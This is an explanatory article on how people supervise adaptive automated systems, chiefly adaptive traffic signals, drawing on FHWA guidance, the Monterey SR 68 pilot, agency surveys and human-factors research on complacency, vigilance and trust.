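# Human supervision of adaptive automated infrastructure and its decline as systems become trusted

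## What does a person supervising an adaptive automated system do?

An adaptive controller changes its own settings in response to measured conditions, without a person approving each change. Some adjust how long traffic signals stay green. Others run the pumps and chillers of a cooling plant, control the speed of a train or steer a car. A person usually remains responsible for noticing when the controller goes wrong. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, a machine acts and a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed.

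A common worry is that supervisors check an automated system less as it proves reliable. This worry combines three claims: that supervisors check little, that they check less over time, and that the decline in checking causes harm. Evidence for one need not support the others. For example, an operator who has never looked at a junction camera checks little, but their checking has not declined. Testing any of these claims requires some idea of what the supervisor should check, which is fairly easy to see with traffic signals.

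### The control loop

An automatic controller runs a loop, usually summarised as sense, estimate, decide, act. Sensors take measurements, software uses them to estimate present conditions, a rule or an optimisation picks an action, and equipment carries it out. The action changes the conditions, which the sensors then measure again. At an adaptive traffic junction, detectors such as wire loops in the pavement or cameras above it sense the traffic. The system estimates the demand on each approach, chooses the green times and changes the lights.

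The software's only information about traffic comes from detectors. *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023), a guide written for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), distinguishes two kinds of detector error. An imprecise detector reports vehicles late, while an inaccurate one misses vehicles (missed calls) or reports vehicles that are not there (false calls). Everyday causes include fog, shadows, and salt grime or cobwebs on the lens of a video detector. A vehicle in one lane can also hide a vehicle in the next, and some radar sensors do not register stopped vehicles.

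The supervisor adds a slower loop around the system's own control loop by watching the results, judging whether they meet the goals, and changing the settings if they do not.

### Fixed-time, vehicle-actuated and adaptive signals

Traffic signals differ in how much they depend on detectors. A fixed-time signal repeats greens of preset length in a preset order. An engineer calculates the lengths from past traffic counts, often with separate plans for different times of day. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, points out that detector failure cannot affect such a signal because it needs no detectors. However, the signal cannot respond to a change in traffic that nobody planned for.

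A vehicle-actuated signal uses detectors to call for a green and to extend it. Each vehicle that crosses the detection zone restarts a short timer, and the green ends when the timer runs out before another vehicle arrives. If traffic keeps coming while vehicles on other approaches wait, a maximum green time ends the phase. FHWA's timing manual notes that this maximum also protects against a broken detector that reports traffic continuously. The length of the green varies from cycle to cycle, but the timer and maximum settings stay as the engineer set them.

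An adaptive signal also recalculates its settings. FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems*, a set of template statements for agencies planning to buy an adaptive system, defines it as one that modifies some or all of its timing parameters in real time as traffic changes. The glossary of the National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual* defines adaptive control more narrowly, as an advanced system that does not operate with time-of-day plans. A system that continuously refines a stored plan meets the FHWA definition but arguably not the manual's. Balke and colleagues count it as adaptive and reserve "traffic-responsive" for systems that only choose among plans an engineer has prepared.

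The adaptive mode becomes standard operation once it runs by default. The fallback is the manual or simpler automatic mode that takes over when the adaptive mode fails or someone switches it off. At a junction, this might be a time-of-day plan or ordinary vehicle-actuated control.

Adaptive control removes some human work and adds other work. FHWA's templates list two of its possible aims as raising staff productivity by automating routine processes and keeping timings current between periodic re-timings. But Balke and colleagues say that it needs more detection, more detector maintenance, extensive field calibration, and highly trained staff to monitor it. An agency that buys the system mainly to free its staff may therefore need better-trained people to monitor it.

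### The supervisor's tasks

Before the controller starts running, someone has to define good control. In FHWA's model documents, the operator can choose among strategies such as keeping traffic flowing smoothly along a main route, maximizing throughput, dividing green time equitably, or keeping queues within the available space. These strategies conflict, because maximizing throughput on the main route can mean longer delays for side streets and turning traffic. A person has to judge whether those delays are acceptable, since this can't be determined from detector readings.

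Monitoring means comparing what the system does with what it should be doing. When the two differ, the supervisor has to diagnose the cause. A queue alone is weak evidence, because queues with different causes can look much alike on a camera. If the queue has formed because the approach gets too little green time, more green time will fix it. If a crash has blocked the road ahead, more green time would only send more vehicles towards the blockage, and the incident scenario in FHWA's documents calls for matching the green time to what the bottleneck can pass.

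To intervene, the supervisor may raise the minimum green time on one approach, substitute another detector or switch the junction to its fallback plan, and must still have the skill to do so. Restoring adaptive control is a separate task, in which someone has to repair the detector, compare its count with an independent one and switch the junction back. The fault comes back if they switch too early, and the junction stays on its fallback plan until someone does.

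Different people do these jobs on very different timescales. The operator on shift works in a control centre. PIARC's *Urban Network Operations*, a reference page from the World Road Association, lists the operator's surveillance tools as detector data, cameras, a video wall, and video "tours" that show one camera after another. A tour of 60 cameras at ten seconds each would show each junction for ten seconds every ten minutes. The control centre also verifies incidents, notifies other responders and informs travellers, so the signals get only part of the operator's attention.

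The engineer who reviews performance works mostly from records. FHWA's templates have the system store traffic volumes, queue lengths and a log of every signal change it makes, and let staff compare days or hours. One sample statement schedules the review quarterly, though each agency fills in its own interval. Records are not always enough, and other FHWA guidance describes field observation by agency staff as often critical to finding localised problems, including poor detector settings. The templates also give operators, engineers and maintenance staff different levels of access, so the person who first notices a fault may not have the authority to correct it.

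The third kind of supervisor is a driver using partial driving automation, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The driver sets a speed, monitors, works out what is going wrong, and brakes or steers. All of this may have to happen within seconds, and no colleague reviews the logs later to catch what the driver missed.

### A junction with a faulty detector

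The following illustration uses round numbers and a deliberately simple controller. A main road and a side road cross at a junction where the signals repeat every 90 seconds. Changeovers take 10 of those seconds, and the controller divides the remaining 80 seconds of green time between the two roads in proportion to demand.

It measures demand as a flow ratio, which the University of Idaho defines as actual flow divided by saturation flow. Saturation flow is the rate at which a queue would cross the stop line if the light stayed green, here 1,800 vehicles an hour on each road. The main road carries 900 vehicles an hour, a flow ratio of 0.50, and the side road carries 450, a ratio of 0.25. The main road therefore gets 80 × 0.50 / 0.75, or about 53 seconds, and the side road gets about 27.

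Now the main-road detector develops a fault and counts only every second vehicle. Its reading falls to 0.25, equal to the side road's, and the controller gives each road 40 seconds of green. The capacity of an approach is its saturation flow multiplied by its green share of the cycle, so the main road can pass 1,800 × 40 / 90 = 800 vehicles an hour.

| | Main road | Side road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles arriving per hour | 900 | 450 |
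| Green with both detectors working | 53 s | 27 s |
| Capacity per hour with both working | 1,067 | 533 |
| Vehicles counted per hour under the fault | 450 | 450 |
| Green under the fault | 40 s | 40 s |
| Capacity per hour under the fault | 800 | 800 |
| Growth of the queue per hour | 100 | 0 |

The main-road queue grows by 100 vehicles an hour, or nearly half a mile in a single lane at the average of 25 feet per vehicle in FHWA's timing manual. Every lamp works, and the controller applies its rule correctly to the numbers it receives. This is a silent failure, a fault that degrades the system's decisions without raising an alarm.

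A detector that fails completely would probably cause less trouble than one that reports only half the traffic. In the detector-fault scenario of FHWA's model documents, the system recognises the failure, alerts maintenance and operations staff, and substitutes data from another detector. If too many detectors in a group fail, it switches to the fallback. The system does none of this for an undercounting detector unless a further test flags its count as implausible.

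Neither the status panel nor watching the lamps would help the operator, and some performance reports would be misleading. If the system uses the same detector to calculate how busy the main road is, it divides the 450 vehicles counted by a capacity of 800 and reports the approach as 56 per cent full. The operator needs evidence from a source other than the faulty detector.

A camera is one such source if the operator watches several cycles in a row. On average, 22.5 vehicles arrive in each cycle and 20 get through, so the queue grows by two or three vehicles every 90 seconds. Arrivals vary so much between cycles that one glance would hardly reveal this. Over several cycles, the operator would see cars still waiting each time the main-road green ends. The operator would also see that the side road needs only about 23 of its 40 seconds of green and is almost empty for the rest.

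The engineer has other evidence. A main-road count of 450 should be investigated if the same hour last week gave 900, and so should a downstream detector that registers far more vehicles than were counted arriving. For both supervisors, it also matters when they look. If traffic on both roads fell by a third after the peak, the main road would receive 600 vehicles an hour against the same capacity of 800, and a queue of 100 would clear in half an hour. An operator who looked then would see nothing wrong, although the detector would be as faulty as before.

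Smaller faults are even harder to notice. The main road needs 45 seconds of green to serve 900 vehicles an hour, and in this example it gets at least that much unless the detector misses more than about 36 per cent of them. If the detector missed one vehicle in four, the road would still get 48 seconds, and no lasting queue would form until demand rose, perhaps months later.

Drivers stuck on the main road may well notice first. FHWA's templates provide for staff to handle complaints as they come in, so the public informally helps with monitoring. Once the operator has diagnosed the problem correctly, the timing is easy to fix. A fixed plan of 53 and 27 seconds would clear a queue of 100 vehicles in about 36 minutes.

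### Complacency, automation bias, vigilance decrement and calibrated trust

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than a stated standard requires, so that the supervisor misses failures or notices them late. Suppose the agency tells operators to watch each approach for three full cycles every hour. An operator who skips two of these checks, and finds a queue only when it is 200 vehicles long, has been complacent. If the agency has no such rule, the same behaviour is much harder to judge, because with hundreds of junctions and few faults, rarely looking at any one of them could be a reasonable use of a shift. An operator who follows a poor rule and misses a fault is not complacent. People may fall below a standard for various reasons, so complacency does not necessarily mean laziness.

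Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, instead of examining the other available information. At the junction, a driver rings to complain and the camera shows a long queue, but the panel shows no alarm and an approach 56 per cent full. The operator tells the caller that the signals are working normally. This operator had contrary evidence available but relied on the panel, whereas the complacent operator never opened the camera view. In practice bias and complacency overlap, and an incident report that records only a missed fault may not contain enough information to tell them apart.

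Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch continuously. An operator watching the camera tour as instructed might overlook the leftover queue late in the watch, even though they would have spotted it in the first few minutes. This decline happens within a single session, whereas checking can drop over months of reliable operation even if every session is short. The engineer who does a quarterly review is little affected by vigilance decrement because they don't watch the system continuously.

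Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is under present conditions, which may differ from its average reliability. If the main-road detector is a camera, an operator with calibrated trust might leave the junction alone on a clear day after a recent count check, and look at it more often in fog. Trust is too low if an operator responds to one bad afternoon by keeping the junction on a fixed plan for a year, long after a technician has repaired the detector. Drivers are then delayed whenever traffic differs from the pattern the plan was designed for.

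## How does an adaptive controller move from trial to standard operation?

An adaptive signal system usually begins as a pilot at a few junctions. Engineers tune it, compare traffic before and after, extend it to more junctions if they like the results, and eventually leave it running by default. During the pilot, the supplier's specialists, the agency's engineers and often a hired consultant all study the same few signals. Some years later, the agency's staff may be the only people still watching, and they usually have other work.

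In 2010, the National Academies published a detailed survey of agencies that had made this transition, as Synthesis 403 of the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP). The questionnaire went to 42 agencies in North America, 34 of which answered, and to several dozen locations elsewhere, where 11 agencies answered. With 45 respondents, a single agency shifts a percentage by about two points, and the answers were self-reported. A few respondents no longer worked for an agency with an adaptive system. The survey is useful as a historical record of how agencies staffed and ran these systems up to 2010.

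### The pilot

Nine signals on State Route 68, between Salinas and the Monterey Peninsula in California, began running adaptively in May 2026. The Transportation Agency for Monterey County, or TAMC (2026), authorised $1.2 million for a five-year pilot. Caltrans, the state transport department, runs the signals, and Miovision supplies the adaptive system. TAMC wants to know whether roundabouts at three of the junctions would justify their cost compared with adaptive signals, so the pilot is mainly a test of traffic performance.

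Miovision, the supplier, and Caltrans share supervision of the system. TAMC's *State Route 68 Corridor Operations Evaluation* (2026), a set of slides for its board in May, describes this arrangement and warns that the system is not "set it and forget it." Miovision set limits on what the system may change, using timing plans and other input from Caltrans, and the system adjusts the signals within those limits. Caltrans monitors the results and moves the limits when necessary, with close help from Miovision for the first few months.

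Caltrans' *Highway 68 Corridor to Move to Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes months of field testing and calibration before the launch. TAMC's *SR68 Corridor Operations & Safety Evaluation* (2026), slides for the June board meeting, gives more precise dates. Caltrans upgraded the controllers and connected the cameras in January. Adaptive testing started on 2 March, stopped from 12 to 23 March, and then continued until full activation on 4 May. The adaptive testing lasted about seven weeks in total, and schools were closed for nearly two of them.

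Specialists find faults when they look closely. The new controllers caused problems in the older roadside cabinets, and the inputs had to be fully rewired for reliable operation. After activation, Caltrans recorded minor outages on 18 and 21 May and erratic traffic counts involving the Laureles Grade junction. *Federal Highway Administration Research and Technology Evaluation Final Report* (Radin, Chajka-Cadin and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier American pilot in Gahanna, Ohio, of ACS Lite, a simplified adaptive system that FHWA developed. The system reduced stops and delay at peak hours, but it worked properly only when its detectors did. When one communications link failed, it often made traffic worse.

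Findings like these are probably more useful to a future supervisor than the average saving in travel time, because they show which parts to check. But they tend to appear only as side remarks. Not every pilot leads to standard operation. Some agencies in the 2010 survey had installed an adaptive system only on probation and removed it after the trial.

### Tuning

Tuning means adjusting the system's many parameters until it works acceptably at particular junctions. The supplier has most of the knowledge at this stage. Agencies in the National Academies survey reported that suppliers and consultants needed about 100 person-days on average to make a system operational, ranging from ten days to a year. Initial training of the agency's staff took about 25 person-days of the supplier's time. Some agencies got a few days, while others could call on the supplier for three or four months.

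The synthesis estimates that a traffic engineer needs at least four to six months to gain a general understanding of an adaptive system, that an experienced signal-timing engineer needs about two, and that proficiency may take years. Monterey went from its first adaptive test to full activation in nine weeks. By these estimates, that was about enough time for an experienced engineer to gain a general understanding of the system, but far too little to become proficient.

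Agency staff may not realise how much they have yet to learn. Only 18 per cent of the agencies surveyed found the working principles difficult. According to the synthesis, this figure is suspect because suppliers usually taught generic principles and everyday operation, and did the harder reconfiguration themselves for a fee. Some agencies that found the system easy also reported problems that suggested a lack of basic knowledge. Radin and colleagues interviewed a state engineer in 2015 who was more aware of the gap. The supplier would visit for a week at a time, and as soon as it left, the staff felt they still had a great deal to learn. The engineer thought four months of uninterrupted study would probably be enough, but did not have the time.

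The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Be sure to conduct a detailed evaluation prior to installing an Adaptive* (2012), a digest of the NCHRP survey, advises agencies to insist on local support from the supplier for at least the first months. This support is useful but temporary, and local staff may not be able to replace it. In Monterey, the nearest maintenance team lacks the expertise to manage or troubleshoot the new controllers, so every complaint about them goes to traffic engineers in San Luis Obispo, in another county.

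Close measurement of the settings also tends to end after the first round of tuning. The synthesis found no field study of the benefits of fine-tuning an adaptive system already in place. Yet several problems that agencies reported, such as long delays on minor movements and poor performance near roadworks, suggested that nobody had adjusted the settings when conditions changed.

### The before-and-after study

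To judge a pilot, evaluators measure traffic under the old timings, switch on the adaptive mode and measure again. Most of the measures concern how traffic moves. A study for the Florida Department of Transportation used travel time, delay, queue length, the share of the lane that the queue filled, and traffic flow. It found that travel time fell by an average of 9.36 per cent. The Illinois Department of Transportation sponsored a comparison of volume, delay and queue length at five junctions in Champaign.

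Evaluation results vary a good deal. Radin and colleagues collected evaluations of systems on the American market between 2002 and 2008, most of which compared the system with time-of-day plans. For SCOOT, a widely used British system, travel time changes ranged from a 29 per cent improvement to a 15 per cent deterioration, with a median improvement of 7 per cent. For ACS Lite, they ranged from a 12 per cent improvement to a 7 per cent deterioration. Some of this variation presumably reflects the quality of the old timings, since an adaptive system looks better when it replaces a neglected plan. According to the Department of Transportation's digest, agencies often have no "before" data.

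In Monterey, TAMC (2026) told its board in March that it had hired GHD, an engineering consultancy, as a third party to compare traffic conditions before and after the adaptive signals began running. In the first results, morning travel time towards the peninsula fell by more than four minutes, and the average speed rose from 19.5 to 21.6 miles an hour. Afternoon travel time in the opposite direction fell by a little under a minute. TAMC's principal engineer, Doug Blise, called the findings preliminary and said the signals had been running for only a short time, according to Monterey County Now's *Full Circle*.

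The June slides compare average delay in one week of April with one week of May:

| Seconds of delay per vehicle | 6–10 April | 11–15 May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road westbound, morning peak | 61.96 | 56.79 | −5.17 |
| Main road eastbound, afternoon peak | 60.38 | 54.32 | −6.06 |
| Side streets, morning peak | 55.43 | 65.63 | +10.20 |
| Side streets, afternoon peak | 46.25 | 74.12 | +27.87 |

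In the afternoon, the saving per vehicle on the main road is much smaller than the loss per vehicle on the side streets. Across these two groups, total delay falls only if eastbound vehicles outnumber side-street vehicles by more than 4.6 to one. That may well be true on a commuter highway, but someone still has to decide whether the trade-off is fair.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Adaptive testing had resumed on 24 March, and TAMC had told its board to expect adjustments through April. The "before" week may therefore include some adaptive operation, in which case the table understates the effect in both directions. Another result in the May slides is hard to reconcile with the headline figure. Driving the corridor eastbound in the afternoon peak took 28 minutes 56 seconds on 17 March, when adaptive testing was suspended, and 33 minutes 9 seconds on 12 May, an increase of more than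 14 per cent. These runs may cover a different stretch or hour from the headline figure, but the slides do not explain the discrepancy. Two single days are also weak evidence either way.

The evaluation also depends on whose instruments take the measurements. In May, the consultants checked Miovision's estimates of time saved against timed drives. Miovision's figure was more favourable in three of the four comparisons. For the main morning flow the two were close, at 4 minutes 20 seconds and 4 minutes. The slides concluded that Miovision's data were valid and that Miovision would carry out a thorough before-and-after study. In June, Caltrans reported that the accuracy of the data was still under review because of erratic traffic counts in May and June. Both statements can be true, since a system can time journeys well and count vehicles badly. But Caltrans also uses the counts to judge the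 system, so an error in them would also affect the evaluation.

By August, the evaluation relied heavily on Miovision's data. TAMC's *Scenic Route 68 Corridor Improvement Project Update* (2026) reports that the median number of westbound vehicles passing the San Benancio Road junction in the morning peak hour rose from 1,110 before activation to 1,143 in May. It then fell to 1,089 in the summer, when schools were closed and traffic was lighter. A computer model had put the figure at 1,101 before activation and 1,188 after. According to the slides, the second modelled figure is within 4 per cent of the May measurement. However, the modelled gain was 87 vehicles an hour, compared with a measured gain of 33.

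At seven of the eight junctions with figures, side-street delay in the morning peak was 10 to 55 per cent longer in summer than before activation. At the eighth it was 20 per cent shorter. Of the 25 public complaints made in 2026 up to mid-August, 20 were about side streets and left turns, so drivers were evidently monitoring the system too, but only for faults that delayed them.

Reports on two Asian rollouts give far less detail. The Thaiger's *Bangkok rolls out adaptive CCTV-AI traffic lights to tackle traffic* reports that travel time fell by about 10 to 41 per cent with the city's new signals, which use data from CCTV cameras. The article is based on a post by the Bangkok Metropolitan Administration and names neither the evaluator nor the method.

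In Beijing's Haidian district, 19 junctions now use a system that can extend a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when a queue builds up. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) gives results for 13 of the 19, where average speed rose by about 21 per cent and a congestion index fell by about 19 per cent. It does not identify who took the measurements or give results for the other six.

None of the three published evaluations tested faults or supervision. Monterey's slides list outages and bad counts, but not how long anyone took to notice them. In principle, an evaluator could easily test this by making one detector undercount, in a simulation or at a quiet hour, and timing how long the staff take to find it. Safety is also hard to judge from a short study. The nine Monterey junctions had 106 collisions in five years, or fewer than two a month, so a few weeks of data could not reveal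 a moderate change.

A travel-time study also measures the system while it is unusually well supervised. Specialists have just tuned it, the supplier is on call, and everyone knows a board is waiting for the results. The measured benefit may not last once that attention ends.

### Expansion

Bangkok has 578 signalised junctions. The city converted 74 of them to the camera-based adaptive system in 2024 and 2025 and plans to convert 50 more in 2026. Another 71 use adaptive loop detectors, and 433 still have fixed-time signals. If staff spent the same total time watching 124 junctions instead of 74, each junction would get 40 per cent less time.

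The city also hopes to end the delays caused by sending staff to a junction to adjust its timings. Fewer visits save time but give staff fewer chances to notice a dirty camera or a queue that the detectors have missed.

Expansion does not necessarily weaken supervision, though. In the National Academies survey, about 90 per cent of agencies with 50 or more adaptive junctions would install the same system again, compared with 47 per cent of agencies with fewer. The synthesis attributes the difference to the money, staff and supplier attention that large systems attract. Satisfied agencies are also more likely to expand, so satisfaction may partly explain the size of their systems. Some agencies reported little interest in building full expertise because adaptive signals were such a small part of their network, so a small pilot that never grows may be at particular risk of neglect.

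The number of adaptive deployments in the United States grew from 54 in 2009 to 224 in 2015, according to yearly counts compiled by Radin and colleagues. Deployments became harder to track after 2012, when FHWA's outreach programme stopped collecting information on adoptions. A university database stopped or greatly reduced its tracking at about the same time. The yearly totals never fall, although one interviewee said that agencies had abandoned many of the systems from before 2008. The totals are therefore probably a better measure of purchases than of systems still in use.

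### Standard operation

The adaptive mode can become the normal one long before a pilot ends. Three weeks after activation, TAMC's slides listed adaptive operation as the "new baseline" for the study of roundabouts. That baseline makes sense for deciding about roundabouts, but it moves attention away from the old timings. TAMC still plans another evaluation in the autumn, once schools have reopened. An adaptive mode also need not run all day to be standard. At least one agency in the NCHRP survey used its adaptive mode only in heavy traffic, because ordinary vehicle-actuated control reacted better at quiet times.

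Because an adaptive controller needs less periodic re-timing, an agency may also lose a regular occasion to check its detectors against an independent count, unless it schedules that check separately.

The National Academies synthesis says that the remaining work shifts from maintenance to operations, and advises agencies to expect to need more engineers and fewer technicians. Agencies often overlooked this change in staffing needs when they bought a system. About 56 per cent of agencies found adaptive signals more demanding to operate than conventional ones, while 21 per cent found them less demanding. Sixty per cent did not have enough staff to operate and maintain their systems to their full potential, and many said that money for new equipment was easier to find than money for running it.

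The evidence on maintenance is less clear. Sixty per cent of agencies found adaptive components more demanding to maintain, yet the survey's cost figures suggested that physical maintenance cost less than for conventional signals. Perhaps the work needed more skill but fewer hours. According to the synthesis, an adaptive system is not "hands-off". If an agency has neither in-house expertise nor money for consultants, the system can go into what the synthesis calls a hibernating mode, in which it keeps running while its performance slowly degrades. The agency may leave it alone until a conventional system replaces it.

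Most agencies did not think that their systems had degraded, but an agency that rarely measures performance would probably give this answer whether or not its systems had degraded. One respondent said that staff could not identify a camera failure unless they monitored the junction all the time. Another could retrieve data for only the previous seven days, which is too short a period to reveal a slow decline. The survey does not include measurements of performance over the years, which would show whether the systems had degraded.

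### Why agencies switch adaptive systems off

Most of the adaptive systems that agencies had installed in the 20 years before the survey were still operating. The few agencies that had switched theirs off gave little detail. One blamed a combination of budget cuts, staff reassignments, and construction work that removed many of the detectors. Others mentioned badly placed detectors, hardware and software problems, or a lack of benefit. One system was incompatible with ramp metering, the signals that control entry to a motorway. Another agency kept part of its system and returned most of the signals to coordinated vehicle-actuated control.

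Radin and colleagues provide later evidence, from 19 interviews and a survey of 212 agencies in 2015. An industry professional told them that Tucson was not running two-thirds of its system. Another said that adaptive control would fail without maintenance, and a third said that engineers had no way to understand whether it was working. These are individual opinions, some from people who sell or advise on such systems, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

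Switching a system off is not always a failure of supervision, because someone has usually looked at the results or the budget and made a decision. A hibernating system may be worse, because nobody has decided anything and it still counts as a working adaptive system.

### Direct control of data-centre cooling

Google moved the cooling of its data centres from human to automatic control in two steps. In 2016, software recommended settings for the cooling plant and operators carried them out. In 2018, Google let the software apply the settings itself while operators supervised. Google said that carrying out the recommendations had required too much effort and supervision from operators. Operators could leave the automatic mode at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rule-based controls. Google also limited the software to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed.

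The change to direct control removed a check that had been part of the operator's job. An operator who has to enter each new setting at least sees it, even if they approve it without much thought. Once the system applies settings itself, the operator doesn't have to look at those that stay within the limits. The limits can stop an extreme action, but a poor setting inside them may waste energy unnoticed. Google's description of the safeguards it designed doesn't show how often operators checked the system afterwards.

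### Direct evidence on signal engineers

The surveys and evaluations described here do not measure how often signal engineers check an adaptive system, or whether they check it less over the years. The NCHRP survey reports training, staffing, costs and satisfaction at one point in time. None of the questions that Radin and colleagues tabulate is about how often staff look at the signals. The evaluations in Monterey, Bangkok and Haidian measured traffic.

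Most agencies in the 2010 survey were short of staff, so it is plausible that many check little. This indirect evidence is much weaker support for a decline in checking, and weaker still for trust as the cause. An agency that loses its only trained engineer will monitor less whether or not its remaining staff trust the system. To separate the effects of trust and staffing, a study would have to follow the same agencies for several years after adoption, using records such as camera views, log-ins and completed reviews. It would also have to account for changes in staffing and in the number of junctions, and compare the checks with the faults that existed.

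## Why do people check a reliable system less often?

An engineer may stop checking an adaptive junction because they trust it, because they have too much other work, or because they have correctly concluded that it seldom fails. A control-room operator may also keep looking but notice less. These causes can overlap, and a busy, trusting operator may still check at a sensible rate. But each cause would leave a different pattern in the records. Competing work and fading vigilance better explain why monitoring is poor than why it would get worse over the years.

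### Other work competes for attention

An operator with several duties has good reason to start with the one that will go wrong without them. A crash needs an immediate phone call, whereas an adaptive junction keeps running whether or not anyone watches it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

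If this explanation is right, checking depends more on current workload than on the system's history. Operators would check less on busy shifts and more on quiet ones, and this pattern would be as strong in the first month as in the fifth year. An operator with nothing else to do would monitor fairly well. Thackray and Touchstone found something like this in 1989, when people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all of its failures.

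*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which presents a computer model of operator performance, notes that monitoring often declines even though automation usually reduces workload. Presumably people put the effort they save into their manual tasks, or their managers give them new ones. Some agencies buy adaptive signals partly to free their staff for other work.

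Competition for attention explains a long-term decline in checking only if the other work grows, for example because a city adds junctions but no staff. If the workload stays the same and checking still falls, something else must have changed. Parasuraman and Manzey's model allows for this because it treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process, in which the person, the situation and the automation together affect where attention goes.

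In a traffic control centre, for example, an operator might watch a junction for one signal cycle when the rule calls for three, because the signal controller is reliable and the afternoon is busy. Nothing is wrong, as usual, and the shortcut does no visible harm, so the next day the operator has a little less reason to watch all three cycles. The operator might have done the full check if they had been new to the job, if the afternoon had been quiet or if the controller had failed that morning.

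Parasuraman and Manzey's model is so broad that almost any fall in monitoring fits some combination of person, situation and machine. They offer it as a heuristic framework for research and design, and it is probably more useful for choosing what to measure than for predicting how much a particular team will check.

### Vigilance fades when faults are rare

The vigilance decrement builds up within a single watch, so it should be as strong with a new system as with an old one. It also concerns how well people look rather than how often, so a log of camera views might show no decline in checking.

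Psychologists disagree about why vigilance fades. One view is that a monotonous task leads people to withdraw their attention and respond mindlessly. Grier and colleagues (2003) dispute this, citing an earlier experiment in which absentminded people did as well as others on a traditional vigilance task but rated it as more mentally demanding. They apparently had to work harder to get the same result, which is hard to explain if they were responding mindlessly. Grier and colleagues then set out to compare people's ratings of workload and stress on a traditional task and a modified one, reasoning that someone who has withdrawn their effort should not find the task demanding.

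This dispute matters for supervision because, if watching takes effort, operators have a reason to skip checks even when a check takes only a minute. A decline in vigilance could then also lead to fewer checks. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible, although many high-stakes jobs depend on sustained attention. Even if they are right, operators may fall only slightly short of perfection when checks are brief and well spaced.

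### Trust grows with each uneventful period

Trust in a machine is roughly the expectation that it will do what its user needs. Each shift without trouble gives an operator some reason to expect another. If trust reduces checking, operators should check less often over months of good operation, even when their workload stays constant. They should check much more often after someone notices a failure, then less often again as trust returns.

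In the doctoral thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) studied such changes in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could leave the three automatic controllers running or take over by hand. They repeatedly rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control while Lee introduced faults. Lee and the thesis supervisor, Neville Moray, published related papers in 1992 and 1994.

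A fault's largest effect on trust came immediately, but the rest was spread over several trials. After a temporary fault, trust fell and then recovered slowly. When the fault continued, trust kept falling until the operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

Lee and Moray described this pattern with an equation in which trust approaches its new level exponentially. If an operator's trust closed a fifth of the remaining gap on each trial, a rate invented here for illustration, about a third of the gap would be left after five trials and about a tenth after ten. An operator whose trust adjusts this slowly will, for a while, be too trusting after a system gets worse and too suspicious after a repair.

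Trust may not recover completely even when the automation does. One possible reason is that people who have switched to manual control can no longer see how well the automatic controller would perform. Similarly, a traffic agency that leaves a repaired junction on its fixed plan collects no evidence that the adaptive mode works again.

How much a fault reduces trust depends on its type as well as its size. In experiments by Moray and others, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant error. A detector that steadily misses half the traffic might therefore reduce trust less than one that occasionally behaves unpredictably, even though the first disrupts traffic more. A fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. That is sensible if the faults have separate causes, but less so if every junction has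 the same type of camera.

Early experience also seems to have a lasting effect on trust. In a 1998 study of drivers' reactions to imperfect traffic information, Fox and Boehm-Davis found that trust held up better when reliability started high and declined than when it started low and improved. An adaptive signal system may perform best during its pilot, when the supplier's specialists are on hand. If the same effect applies to traffic staff, they could keep trusting the system for some time after it has deteriorated.

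How trust first forms is less settled. Muir and Moray (1996) concluded from a pasteurisation experiment that trust begins as faith in the machine, then rests on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

### Stated trust and actual monitoring

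The trust explanation requires both that trust rises and that people who trust a system more look at it less. The fourth experiment in Lee's thesis directly supports the second claim, since operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

In the same thesis, a statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. This is a strong relationship, but it concerns the choice between automatic and manual control, and someone can leave a controller on all day while still checking it every minute. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of trust from the effects of self-confidence and individual biases.

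Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. In both of their studies, trust rose and monitoring performance fell as the system became more reliable. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system.

The trust explanation predicts this, but that does not establish that trust caused the decline. Greater reliability could have raised trust and, separately, given people fewer reasons to check. To test whether trust itself has an effect, an experimenter would have to change people's trust while keeping the system's reliability the same, perhaps by describing the system differently to different people, and then count how often they checked it.

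Differences between individuals are even harder to reconcile with a simple link. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for those with low scores. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues developed a new questionnaire and described the tendency it measures as similar to trust but distinct from it.

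People may also reduce their effort without trusting a system too much. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, people put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. Yet they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. Fact-checking with AI advice is different from supervising a controller, but the result shows why an agency should count how often people check a system rather than infer it from a trust survey.

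### Fewer failures can justify fewer checks

A supervisor who checks less as failures become rarer may be acting sensibly. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that the human-factors specialist Gemma Innes-Jones described this choice in 2012. The operator weighs the lower workload of monitoring less against the perceived risk that the automation will fail.

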